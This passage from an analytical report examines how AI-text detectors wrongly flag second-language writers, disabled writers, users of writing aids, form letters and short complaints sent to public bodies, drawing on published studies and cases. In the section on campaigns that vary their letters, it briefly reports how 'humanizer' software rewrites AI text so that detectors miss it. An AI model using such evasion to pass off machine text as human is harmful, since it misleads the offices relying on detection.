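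The paper reports recall, which here seems to mean the share of human essays that a detector correctly passed. Its other figures don't quite fit that reading, so the numbers are best treated as approximate. Desklib passed 77% of the learners' essays and 85% of the others', which implies false positive rates of about 23% and 15%. RADAR's rates were nearly even, at about 37% and 35%. The other two detectors wrongly flagged more than three-quarters of both groups. The learners' false positive rate was at most about one and a half times the others', whereas in Liang's comparison non-native writers had twelve times the rate of native writers.

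Pupils who grow up in American schools may know English better than adults who learned it abroad, which could partly explain the smaller gap. The three researchers work for the company behind Grammarly, which sells its own detector, but that detector was not among the four they tested.

Li and Wan's own experiment also kept the task constant. They used 5,138 short essays by students across Asia, plus a small group of native speakers, all written on the same two topics, part-time jobs and a smoking ban in restaurants. Proficiency in English affected the accuracy of all ten detectors. One of them, Binoculars, was more accurate on the learners' essays (93–95%) than on the native speakers' (90%).

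We can learn almost nothing about false flags on learners from that result. For each human essay, the dataset contains 12 that language models wrote in imitation of that kind of student. Human essays are therefore under 8% of the total, so accuracy mostly measures how well a detector catches the imitations. A detector could wrongly flag every learner in the collection and lose less than 8 points of accuracy. The native group also had only 73 people.

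### What the testing industry managed

ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, has built detectors for essays on its exams. Yang Jiang, a research scientist there, reports that they identified ChatGPT's answers to GRE questions with close to 100% accuracy. The team compared results for native and non-native speakers and found little sign of bias. Jiang's colleague Hao (2026) argues in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that a carefully developed detector need not be unfair to non-native writers.

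ETS has a commercial interest in showing that it can police its exams, but the result is plausible because the company had advantages that most developers lack. It knew the questions in advance. Candidates wrote in a supervised room, so it could be sure which essays were human. It also had a great many human essays from both native and non-native speakers, from which a detector could learn that plain English in a GRE answer is often written by a person.

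Hao says AI text is easier to detect in exams than in open settings, because fixed questions and time limits narrow the range of what people write. Accurate detection in open settings, he writes, remains "an unresolved challenge". A complaints inbox is a very open setting. A consultation that asks every resident the same three questions is closer to an exam, and a council could generate a few hundred chatbot answers to those questions for comparison, but it still wouldn't have answers written by people under supervision, whether learners or anyone else.

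### Current commercial detectors on second-language English

An office would probably buy a commercial detector, so the figures for those products matter most. Few independent tests give a separate false positive rate for second-language writers, and their results conflict.

In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on abstracts of research papers, some written by people, some generated and some improved by a chatbot. The tools' errors affected non-native authors and certain disciplines more. Abstracts are hard for a detector because they are short and formulaic, but so are many letters to a council. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also cites a 2026 test by Stowe and colleagues in which English learners' essays were labelled machine-written more often across sixteen systems.

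*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a recent systematic review about medical students, found a median false positive rate across six experiments of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to be falsely accused. These figures are very close to Liang's but conflict with Plagramme's results on Liang's own essays. They probably describe an older generation of tools, so they are not a reliable guide to a product bought in 2026, but that doesn't mean the problem has gone away.

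Turnitin eventually published its own comparison. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. This is reassuring for universities, where most coursework is longer, but nearly the opposite for public bodies, because a typical Change.org petition or a tenant's complaint about damp is well under that length.

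The overall false positive rate a vendor advertises doesn't show how often its detector wrongly flags second-language writers. Suppose a council receives 1,000 complaints that people wrote themselves, 100 of them from second-language writers. Its detector flags 10% of those 100 and 0.1% of the other 900, which makes about 11 false flags, 10 of them on second-language writers. The overall rate is only 1.1%, so the vendor can truthfully advertise that the detector gets human text right about 99% of the time.

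Many people writing in a second language also use AI to translate. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) warns that commercial detectors add to the risk for them. A flag on a translated letter may correctly indicate AI use and still shut out someone whose words and grievance are her own.

### Where the bias holds and where it doesn't

| Test | Detector | Second-language writers flagged | Native writers flagged |
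|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, English essays | Average of seven, 2023 | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, the same English essays | Plagramme | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Basu and colleagues, US school essays | Desklib | about 23% | about 15% |
| Basu and colleagues, US school essays | RADAR | about 37% | about 35% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech essays | Word-counting classifier | 8.7% | 6.2% |
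| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech essays | Retrained neural network | 32.6% | 37.7% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech essays | Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Not all AI detectors are biased against non-native writers. The tools Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 were heavily biased, but three quite different detectors showed no such bias in Czech. In English, the gap has narrowed, but studies still find it. The tests that found the smallest gap used either a detector trained on essays by both native and non-native writers or writing by pupils who were learning English in American schools.

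Plagramme flagged 2% of the learners' essays in Czech and 23% in English, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. These results are the best argument against calling any one product fair or unfair. Fairness tests on university coursework would be of little use to a council screening 150-word complaints, and tests in English would be of no use to a Prague office screening submissions in Czech.

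An office that tests its detector on old complaints, as suggested earlier, could also compare second-language writers with everyone else, but few offices record anyone's first language. Requests for an interpreter or a translated reply would identify some of these writers, but mostly those with the weakest English, who make the most mistakes and may be the least likely to be flagged. The sample also has to be large. If a detector flags none of 30 old letters, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 10%, and it takes about 300 letters with no flags to lower that limit to about 1%. Many councils won't have 300 letters that they know came from second-language writers, so they can't rule out a serious gap in false positive rates between these writers and everyone else.

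## False flags on disabled writers and users of writing aids

An office usually knows even less about its correspondents' disabilities than about their first languages. Suppose two tenants in the same damp block write to the council. One is autistic and types her complaint without help, in numbered paragraphs that give the date and each room's temperature. Her neighbour has dyslexia, so he types what he can and asks a chatbot to tidy it up. If the council's detector flags both letters, only the flag on hers is an error, because a machine did work on his. In either case, the council may end up ignoring a tenant whose home is damp.

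The risk of being wrongly shut out depends on how often detectors flag the unaided writing of disabled people and, for people who use writing aids, on how much help a text can have before a detector calls it AI.

### Unaided writing by autistic people

Summer Chambers and Matthew Kelley of George Mason University studied unaided writing in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 popular forums where people also tell long personal stories or ask for advice. They kept one post per person and dropped posts under 1,000 characters. To keep the groups apart, they removed posts from the popular forums that mentioned autism or whose writers also posted in the autism forums. They also tried to filter out people writing about an autistic relative.

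The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. But the autism-forum posts were shorter on average, and shorter posts were flagged more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore took the 33,216 posts longer than 300 words, cut each to 300 words and ran the detector again. This time it flagged 1.7% of the autism-forum posts and 1.2% of the others.

An odds ratio compares the odds of a flag in the two groups of forums, where the odds are the number of flagged posts divided by the number of unflagged ones. At 300 words, the autism forums had about 17 flagged posts for every 983 unflagged (0.0173), and the general forums had 12 for every 988 (0.0121), which gives a ratio of about 1.4. The published ratio is 1.50, with a sampling error range of about 1.2 to 1.8. It differs from 1.4 because the published calculation used the detector's scores and adjusted for date,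 word length, sentence length and perplexity. At 300 words, the gap amounts to only about five extra false flags per 1,000 posts. For full-length posts, the published ratio was 1.25.

Perplexity doesn't explain the gap, and nobody knows what the detector was reacting to. Clinical manuals describe autistic people's language as formal, repetitive and pedantic, which suggests predictable wording and so low perplexity, but perplexity was slightly higher in the autism forums. Other research describes autistic language as full of unusual phrases and invented words, which would raise perplexity.

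The detector is the study's biggest weakness. OpenAI built it in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. No office would choose it today, but one could still use it without knowing. When Chambers and Kelley tried a free detection website, its scores matched those from OpenAI's detector to two decimal places, so the site was probably running the same model.

Forum membership is also a rough stand-in for autism, since some people in the autism forums aren't autistic and some in the general forums are. Mixing the groups tends to shrink the measured gap, so Chambers and Kelley suspect the real one is larger. They may be right, but the forums also differ in topic, and perhaps in their users' age and fluency in English, so part of the gap may have other causes.

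Some posts date from as late as 2024, so language models may have written a few of them. Those posts probably account for few of the flags, because at 300 words the detector flagged posts from 2020 onwards less often than older ones. The study also left out posts under 1,000 characters, roughly 200 words, which is a larger problem for a public office because many complaints and petitions are shorter than that.

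Chambers and Kelley say a better experiment would confirm each participant's diagnosis. No such study was found for autism or any other disability, though one may exist. Turnitin says it takes care not to penalise unusual writing styles, but that assurance can't replace a measured error rate.

### People who say they were falsely accused

A gap of five posts in a thousand is small compared with the problems neurodivergent writers describe. Chambers and Kelley collect several of their accounts. One professor, accused of using AI to write emails, attributed the accusation to being autistic and said other autistic people often have the same experience. An autistic student blamed her "formulaic" style. Two academics, Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, ran their own writing through several detectors and got far more false flags than the vendors advertise. Neurodivergent students and writers then contacted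 them with similar stories.

The best-documented case is Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State. In November 2024 he handed in a history essay that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. Newsday reported that he has language and auditory processing disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *Judge exonerates Adelphi student previously accused of plagiarism by professor* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he is also on the autism spectrum. He had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's programme for students with disabilities, and he argued in his lawsuit that his disabilities and the tutoring had shaped its style, according to Newsday. Two other detectors classified the essay as human-written.

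In January 2026 a judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, but she did not find that Turnitin was biased. She faulted the university for ignoring the other two detectors and for letting the same professor decide both the case and the appeal. Newby's history professor says the student admitted using Grammarly, an automated writing assistant, but Newby says he mentioned only his tutors' help with grammar. The case took more than a year and cost his family a six-figure sum. Someone whose complaint about damp is wrongly rejected is unlikely to spend that much to contest the decision.

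A University of Michigan undergraduate with anxiety and obsessive compulsive disorder was also accused of using AI, though her case involved no commercial detector. According to Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, she says an instructor misread her formal tone and meticulous structure as signs of AI use. By her account, he gave an AI program her outline and instructor feedback, then treated the resemblance between its output and her essay as proof. Almost any essay written from that outline would have resembled hers.

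Even a more careful version of this method produces false flags. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes a test in which researchers generated 45 AI reviews of each scientific paper and trained a classifier on how closely other reviews resembled them. The classifier still labelled 2–4% of reviews people wrote unaided as AI-generated. A council that compared residents' answers with a set of chatbot answers could expect similar errors.

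Accounts like these show that false accusations happen and how hard they are to undo. They can't show how common such accusations are, or whether disabled people receive more of them, because they don't include people who were never accused. The Reddit study compares two groups, but only for one old detector and casual writing.

The two kinds of evidence may conflict less than they seem to. A student hands in many pieces of work, so even a low rate adds up. Over 50 pieces, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 58% at the autism-forum rate and 45% at the general rate, if each flag were independent of the last. They probably aren't independent, because some people's styles may trigger flags repeatedly and others' never. Chambers and Kelley used one post per person, so their 1.7% could mean that every autistic writer has a small risk or that a few have a very high one. In the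 second case, one of those few who writes to the council every month about her care could be flagged repeatedly.

Human readers also made many of these accusations, with or without software. Chambers and Kelley point to a university admissions officer whose personal list of signs of AI writing closely resembled descriptions of how autistic people tell stories. If a council asks an officer to review flagged letters, he may see the autistic tenant's numbered paragraphs as confirmation of the flag.

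### Grammar checkers and light rewriting

Spelling mistakes might stop a detector that looks for predictable wording from flagging the neighbour's uncorrected letter, as they might for second-language writers. Correcting the mistakes would remove that protection.

Grammar correction alone seems to do limited harm with at least one current detector. The peer-review study took 100 reviews that scientists had written by 2017, accepted every suggestion Grammarly's proofreader made, and ran the results through Pangram. Pangram had labelled every unedited review "human". It labelled 89 of the edited reviews "human", 11 "mixed" and none "AI". With only 100 reviews, the true rate of "AI" labels could be as high as about 3%. An office that acted on "mixed" labels would flag about one in nine people who used a grammar checker this way. The rate could be higher for people with dyslexia, whose drafts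 usually need more corrections than a scientist's.

In the same study, five language models polished old reviews under instructions to improve grammar, flow and clarity without changing the meaning. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%. Pangram labelled about three-quarters "human", but GPTZero labelled only 10.5% "human" and most of the rest "mixed". Either product would treat the dyslexic tenant fairly well if the council acted only on "AI" labels. If the council also acted on "mixed" labels, GPTZero would flag almost everyone in his position.

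A writer's risk of being flagged would also depend on which chatbot they used. Pangram applied the label "AI" to 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, compared with 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

Other experiments found much higher rates. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested abstracts of research papers from 2013–2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After Gemini 3 Flash refined them, Pangram flagged 64.4% and GPTZero 37.6%. Gemini's instructions were to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, rather than only correct grammar, so many of the changes probably went beyond what a spellchecker does.

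In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tried to control the amount of editing. They had five models revise each of 300 human texts, of six kinds, either to a set degree, from "extremely minor" to "major", or by a set percentage of words. They discarded revisions that drifted too far from the original meaning and ran 12 detectors on the remaining 14,700 or so. Before any editing, most of the detectors wrongly flagged 1–8% of the human texts. After GPT-4o made "extremely minor" edits, such as adding commas and capital letters, the rates ranged from about 10% to 75% across detectors.

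GPTZero flagged 64.7% of texts and Pangram flagged 42.6% after "extremely minor" edits by Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model. These edits may have been larger than described. Across all four degrees of editing, Saha and Feizi discarded more than a third of Llama-2's revisions for drifting from the original, but only 4% of GPT-4o's. A weak model may change more than the user asked for, such as rewriting a sentence when asked to fix a comma.

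Many detectors responded about equally to light and heavy editing. One classifier flagged 47.7% of texts after minor polishing and 52.0% after major polishing. An office could not use such a detector to distinguish people who had used software to correct a letter from people who had let it rewrite the letter.

| Human text and what software did to it | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, unedited | 0% AI or mixed | 1% AI |
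| Peer reviews, all Grammarly suggestions accepted | 0% AI, 11% mixed | not tested |
| Peer reviews, polished by five models | 3.1% AI, about 22% mixed | 3.4% AI, about 86% mixed |
| Abstracts from 2013–2015, unedited | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Abstracts from 2013–2015, refined by Gemini 3 Flash | 64.4% flagged | 37.6% flagged |
| Six kinds of text, "extremely minor" edits by Llama-2-7B | 42.6% flagged | 64.7% flagged |

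The rows cover different product versions, kinds of text and definitions of a flag, any of which could help explain the gaps between them. The instructions given to the software seem to be one of the main causes. In the peer-review study, Pangram's "AI" labels rose from about 3% to about 20% under looser instructions that didn't tell the model to preserve the content. Few people who ask a chatbot to "make this sound better" will also tell it to preserve the content.

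The problem also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that detectors were significantly less accurate when human-written articles had been lightly polished.

Better tools may separate editing from full drafting. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human texts with 273,420 AI-edited versions and about 40,000 texts that models wrote from scratch. The texts written from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts and spread their words more evenly. The edited texts were only slightly more varied than the originals, and their words were less evenly spread. Simple measures of style could therefore distinguish edited text from generated text fairly well, but were much worse at distinguishing edited text from untouched human writing.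 *MixDetect* (2026) describes a tool that estimates which words an AI changed. This is more useful than one score for the whole letter, but it would still rank a person with severe dyslexia as a heavy user of AI, because he needed more words changed.

### Word prediction, dictation and communication devices

None of these experiments tested the other aids that disabled people use to write, so the risks from those aids have to be inferred from how the aids and the detectors work.

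Word prediction offers the user a few likely next words, which saves effort for someone with a tremor or weak hands but also makes the text more predictable. Suppose a man wants to write that the lift "has conked out again". A model might assign those four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.002, 0.9 and 0.1 (these numbers are also invented), for a perplexity of about 13. His phone suggests "is not working again", and he accepts it because each tap on a small key hurts. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 3.6. He chose every word, but a detector that flags low perplexity would be more likely to flag him. It is unclear how a classifier would score him.

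A plain transcript from dictation software should keep the speaker's own wording, and any misheard words would make the text harder to predict. The risk of a false flag rises if the software also uses a language model to remove hesitations and repair sentences. Saha and Feizi's results give some reason for concern. Of their six kinds of text, detectors flagged "speech" most after "extremely minor" polishing, at 33–56% depending on the model that did the polishing. The speeches were apparently TED talks, though, which speakers rehearse, so they aren't much like a dictated complaint.

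Communication devices help people who can't easily speak or type. The user may pick stored phrases or symbols, and some devices can expand a few keywords into sentences. A woman with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, might give all the facts by selecting "carer", "late", "Tuesday" and "no lunch". Her device then supplies nearly all the wording of the sentence "My carer arrived late on Tuesday, so I did not get any lunch."

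The closest test of this is again in the peer-review study. The researchers extracted the main points from human reviews and had language models write them out in full. Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI" and another 5.8% "mixed", and GPTZero labelled 89.4% "AI". These rates exaggerate her risk in one way, because the models could draw on the scientific paper and made the notes about four times longer. Her message is also much shorter than a review, and detectors have trouble classifying short texts as either human or AI.

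People with intellectual disabilities may use a chatbot in much the same way, explaining a problem in conversation and letting the software write the letter. Some would ask for short, simple sentences that they can check themselves. The peer-review researchers added similar style instructions to their polishing prompts, including "use short sentences", and Pangram still labelled 2.4% of the results "AI", close to the rate without the instructions. But the starting texts were fluent reviews by scientists, so the test doesn't show what happens when the software does most of the writing.

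### When the flag is correct

A detector's flag on the letter about the missed lunch would be correct, since AI wrote the sentence, but that doesn't justify the council discarding the letter. AI wording is only a rough clue that names are forged or supporters invented, and it is especially poor evidence against people who can't write without software.

The council's rule burdens the woman with aphasia more than a fluent writer, though the council might reply that it treats everyone alike because anyone can avoid a flag by writing without AI. A fluent writer can do that in ten minutes, while she may need a whole afternoon or be unable to do it. Her device is an accommodation, a change that lets a disabled person do something on roughly the same terms as others. If the council tells her to resubmit in her own words, it will get "carer late Tuesday no lunch", which an officer may find easier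 to ignore than the sentence he rejected. Disability law may also limit how far a public body can apply such a rule.

A better objection is that the device may have misstated her complaint. Perhaps the carer came on time and the lunch delivery was late. The peer-review study found that language models told only to polish a review sometimes added technical points the reviewer hadn't made. Someone with aphasia may struggle to spot such an addition in fluent prose. This is a good reason for the council to confirm the facts with her, but not to discard the letter, which would lose the whole complaint over a wrong detail. The check also has to suit her, because she may find a phone call as hard as writing. CAPTCHAs and identity checks can exclude disabled people too.

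The council could instead let people tick a box saying that they used an accessibility aid. If it accepts the tick without proof, it protects disabled residents, but anyone can get past the detector by ticking the box, including a firm sending 400 forged letters. If it asks for proof, residents have to send medical evidence to complain about a missed lunch, and some would rather not complain. The Michigan student can't sue as "Jane Doe", according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), so she has to attach her name to her psychiatric diagnoses to pursue her claim.

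## False flags on form letters, legal wording and short messages

Many people who write to a public body start from someone else's wording. A tenants' union might publish a model complaint about damp, with gaps for the name, address and date, and include the sentence "My landlord is in breach of section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985", which refers to the law that makes landlords in England responsible for many repairs. A member who fills in the gaps has used no AI, but her letter is short, formal and full of set phrases, all of which can make a false flag more likely.

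### Why set phrases look machine-made

A language model can predict the words after "the Landlord and" with near certainty. If it gives "Tenant", "Act" and "1985" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 (invented, like the earlier ones), the perplexity of those three words is about 1.1, where the lowest possible value is 1. "Dear Sir or Madam" and a heading such as "Details of my complaint" are nearly as predictable. The tenant can reword a greeting, but she has to copy a citation exactly for it to be useful.

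Detectors have flagged even the US Constitution as AI-written, according to a 2023 Ars Technica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, explained that the Constitution appears so often in training data that many models learn to produce similar text. Pangram's developers now won't release any new version that flags the Declaration of Independence, according to *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025). Nobody runs that check on a tenants' union's model complaint, although it may quote a law that also appears on thousands of web pages.

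### The Czech thesis abstracts

The Czech study of learners' essays by Al Ali and colleagues also tested detectors on the formulaic prose of 1,655 university thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The classifier that only counted words flagged 80.2% of them as AI-written. It had flagged 1.0% of human texts of the kind it was trained on, mostly news and magazines, so an office that tested it only on newspaper articles would have expected almost no false flags.

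The neural network flagged 66.2% of the abstracts, and 35.0% after the researchers retrained it with random characters. Plagramme, the commercial product, flagged 4 in a sample of 100.

The study didn't establish why the detectors flagged the abstracts. The abstracts' wording was predictable, with an average perplexity of about 10, close to the 8.5 of GPT-4o's texts in the training data and far below the 27 of the human texts there. But the detectors' scores barely followed perplexity, and the word-counter doesn't calculate it. Unfamiliar words don't explain the result either. About 17% of the words in the abstracts were missing from the word-counter's vocabulary, compared with 22% in the learners' essays, and it flagged only 8.7% of those essays. Perhaps the abstracts happened to share their formal vocabulary with GPT-4o's texts.

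The word-counter also flagged 82.1% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, when some students were probably using ChatGPT. This was almost the same rate as for earlier abstracts, so its flags were practically useless for identifying who had used AI.

A complaint about damp contains more concrete words, such as "mould" and "boiler", than a thesis abstract, so detectors could have a much lower error rate on complaints like this.

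### Résumés, medical papers and government pages

Some detectors rarely flag formulaic human writing by mistake. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 192 résumés from before 2020. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none, Originality.ai flagged about 0.1%, and an open classifier trained on GPT-2 text flagged 69%. For each detector and genre, they chose the threshold that best separated the human texts from the AI ones. An office can't do this with its own mail because it doesn't know which letters were written by AI. The résumés were also long, averaging about 790 words.

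Results on medical prose conflict. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3*, the developers' own description of the product, that the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of 65,053 biomedical papers. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, cites misclassification rates of up to about 8% for human-written medical informatics manuscripts in some types of journal.

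Pangram's false positive rate on recipes was 0.23%, more than 50 times its rate on academic essays. Emi, one of Pangram's developers, explains that recipes are short, often lack full sentences and are rarer online than medical papers. Medical papers are formulaic, but so many are available that the detector has learned what human ones look like. Complaint letters seem closer to recipes in availability, since few people publish them.

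Pangram's developers also warn against using it on templates. Emi advises customers not to screen "template based writing", and Masrour and colleagues list "templated or automated writing" among the kinds of text more prone to false flags. Neither gives an error rate for it. The Decoder reports that the newer Pangram 4 has an advertised rate of one false flag per 24,000 documents, but eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* notes that the detector's stated limits also exclude templated writing. A council therefore can't use the advertised rate to estimate how often the detector would wrongly flag the tenants' union's letter.

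The detector with the fewest false flags can vary with the kind of writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an open version of Pangram made fewer false flags than Binoculars on government and university websites but more on commercial ones.

### Why errors rise in short texts

Many detectors give each word, or piece of a word, a score and then average the scores. An average of 20 numbers swings more widely than an average of 200, so short human texts more often land above the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how much more often:

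false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length the threshold was set for, and z is how many standard deviations the threshold sits above the average human score at that length. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. A developer who wants a 1% false positive rate on 200-token texts needs z = 2.33. A token is a word or piece of a word, and 200 tokens is roughly 150 English words. At 50 tokens, scores spread twice as widely, so the same threshold sits only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and the false positive rate rises to about 12%.

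Janga and Zhan then tested real detectors on passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, and on AI versions of them. For Binoculars, they set a threshold to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens and applied it to shorter ones. They also tried resetting the threshold at each length to keep the false positive rate near 5%:

| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, threshold set at 200 tokens | AI texts caught, threshold reset for each length |
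|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Resetting the threshold protects people who write short messages, but the detector then misses most AI text.

The formula assumes that the average human score stays the same at every length. That was true of Binoculars but not of a detector that measures only predictability, because the first words of any passage have little context and are hard to predict. Short human texts therefore scored as less AI-like, and the threshold set for 200-token texts flagged only 1.0% of human texts at 10 tokens. The detector also caught hardly any AI text at that length.

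The passages were the openings of longer texts, cut off at a fixed length, so results may differ for a complete 40-word complaint. But other studies also report detector errors on short texts. Ozaman's *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that detectors on their default thresholds wrongly flag short human texts in Kazakh. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it cleared averaged 421. In a test described in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector got worse as the researchers shortened essays from 250 words to 50.

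The best commercial detectors wrongly flag far fewer short texts. On texts under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of 0–2.5% for Pangram and 0–3.3% for GPTZero, depending on genre, compared with 29–49% for the open classifier. They had only 160 human texts of that length, so a single mistake could move a genre's rate by several points. False flags are less of a concern on longer texts. When Epoch AI ran several detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words, only Originality.ai flagged any.

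### Minimum lengths

Companies that sell detectors usually state a minimum length. Turnitin's *File requirements for an AI writing report* sets a minimum of 300 words of long-form prose. The company raised the minimum from 150 words within weeks of the tool's launch because longer texts gave more accurate results, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). According to *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view*, iThenticate counts only sentences in paragraphs that make up a longer piece, so a complaint written as a numbered list might contain almost no qualifying text.

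Pangram (2025) explains its minimum text length with the word "delve", which appears nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing. Anyone can use the word once, so the detector needs the surrounding text to tell the difference. The minimum was 50 words at that time, and *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives 75. Originality.ai requires 100 words on its website (*Minimum Word Counts For Scans*). Winston AI accepts 500 characters but recommends at least 300 words.

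Here is how a petition of 110 words, the Change.org median given earlier, would fare:

| Product | Stated minimum | A 110-word petition |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 300 words | too short |
| Winston AI | 500 characters, or roughly 85 words | accepted, but far below the recommended length |
| Originality.ai, website | 100 words | accepted |
| Originality.ai, automated connection | none | accepted |
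| Pangram 3.1 | 75 words | accepted |

An office would probably send emails to a detector through an automated connection, because staff won't paste thousands of them into a website. Originality.ai does not apply its minimum length to text sent this way, so it would score a message as short as "My bin has not been emptied for three weeks, please help", although the company warns that accuracy falls below 100 words.

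### One letter from 5,000 people

A false positive rate is usually a rate per text, so multiplying it by the number of letters gives a reliable estimate of false flags only when the letters are written separately. Suppose the rate is 1%. If 5,000 people each write their own letter, the office would expect about 50 false flags, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. If they all send the same letter, the detector in effect makes one decision, because names and addresses are unlikely to change the score much. It would flag all 5,000 letters in one campaign out of 100 and none in the other 99.

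The average is still 50 wrongly flagged letters per campaign. Losing 50 scattered letters from a consultation hardly changes the published result, but a single mistake about a campaign's form letter can remove nearly everyone on one side.

An office can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on old complaints, but form letters can also distort that estimate. Suppose the office tests 6,000 letters from before ChatGPT, 5,000 of them copies of one campaign letter, and the detector flags 10 of the other 1,000. The false positive rate appears to be 83.5% if the detector flags the campaign letter and 0.17% if it doesn't. Counting the campaign letter once gives about 1% either way, which is a much better estimate for individually written letters.

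Suppose each member adds something to the template. The template has 100 words with a perplexity of 7.4, and the detector flags anything below 9. One tenant adds 20 words about her son's inhaler and the black mould behind his cot. These words are hard to predict, with a perplexity of about 55, so they raise the average for the whole letter to 10.3, and it passes. Her neighbour adds ten polite words thanking the council for its time, with a perplexity of about 2.7. They lower his letter's average to 6.7, and the detector flags it. An officer who sees some copies pass and others fail might conclude that the first group came from real residents and the second from bots.

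Classifiers can produce a similar split. According to eesel AI, Pangram 4 reads a document in overlapping windows and smooths the results, so the same paragraph can be labelled differently depending on the text around it. A detector that wrongly flags the template as AI-written but correctly labels the tenant's own sentence human might also label her letter "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* linked that label to many more false flags on old essays.

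### Campaigns that vary their letters

Steven Balla, who studies mass comment campaigns, described them to Federal News Network as identical and near-duplicate comments that organisations sponsor and their supporters submit. He pointed out that such campaigns once used postcards. Variation among the comments isn't new either. Emery and Emery, who taught courses on federal rulemaking, wrote in 2005 that interest groups had encouraged members to make it hard for agencies to treat their comments as form letters.

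A group can now ask a chatbot for 5,000 versions of a letter. A detector may confuse these with a volunteer's campaign template or a tenants' union's model complaint, because all of them are formal, orderly and full of stock phrases. If it flagged them all as AI-written, it would be right about the chatbot's versions and wrong about the volunteer's template, though real supporters may have sent both.

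A professional campaign also has a better chance of avoiding the flag because it can use "humanizer" software, which rewrites AI text to look human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites remained detectable after humanizing. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most text humanized with StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most cases. The protection therefore depends on both the humanizer and the detector, but a tenants' union volunteer who typed the template herself has no reason to use a humanizer.

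### Who relies on templates

According to *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, part of a study of advocacy groups' campaigns, most public participation in federal rulemaking comes from such campaigns, and people seldom take part alone, partly because it is hard to find out that a rule is open for comment.

The same is probably true of complaints. A landlord's solicitor can write a fresh letter that cites the right law, but a tenant who has never complained before may not know that section 11 exists until she sees it in the model letter. Using her own words would reduce her risk of being flagged by some detectors, but she might leave out the sentence that makes the complaint legally effective.

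### Whether losing form letters matters

Some rulemaking experts would say that little is lost when an agency ignores form letters. The US government tells the public on its comment site, Regulations.gov, that one well-supported comment often carries more weight than a thousand form letters (*Preventing Mass Comment Wars*, The Regulatory Review, 2021). Rena Steinzor, a law professor, argues in *Mass Comments in Administrative Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) that agencies should neither count nor consider repeated comments that add no verifiable, useful information. Pierce argues in *Mass Comments Should Be Discouraged* that agencies should teach the public which comments help.

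Campaigns also rarely get what they ask for. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* compared their requests with the final rules on five points, such as which businesses a rule covered and when it took effect. About 19% of the comments matched the outcome on all five points, and 54% matched on none. Even where they matched, the campaign may not have caused the outcome.

In rulemaking, an agency needs each argument only once, so it can read one copy of a form letter and set the repeats aside. Text matching can find the repeats without any judgement about whether AI wrote them. If 5,000 people send the same letter and a detector wrongly flags it, the agency loses every copy, including the one it needed to read.

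The objection is much weaker where the number of responses matters, as in consultations that publish percentages, and it hardly applies to complaints. If 300 tenants of one landlord send the same model letter, they are asking for repairs to 300 different flats. One of them may have added that her boiler sets off the carbon monoxide alarm, and if the council's detector flags the template, staff may never read that sentence.

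## Real people who did write with AI

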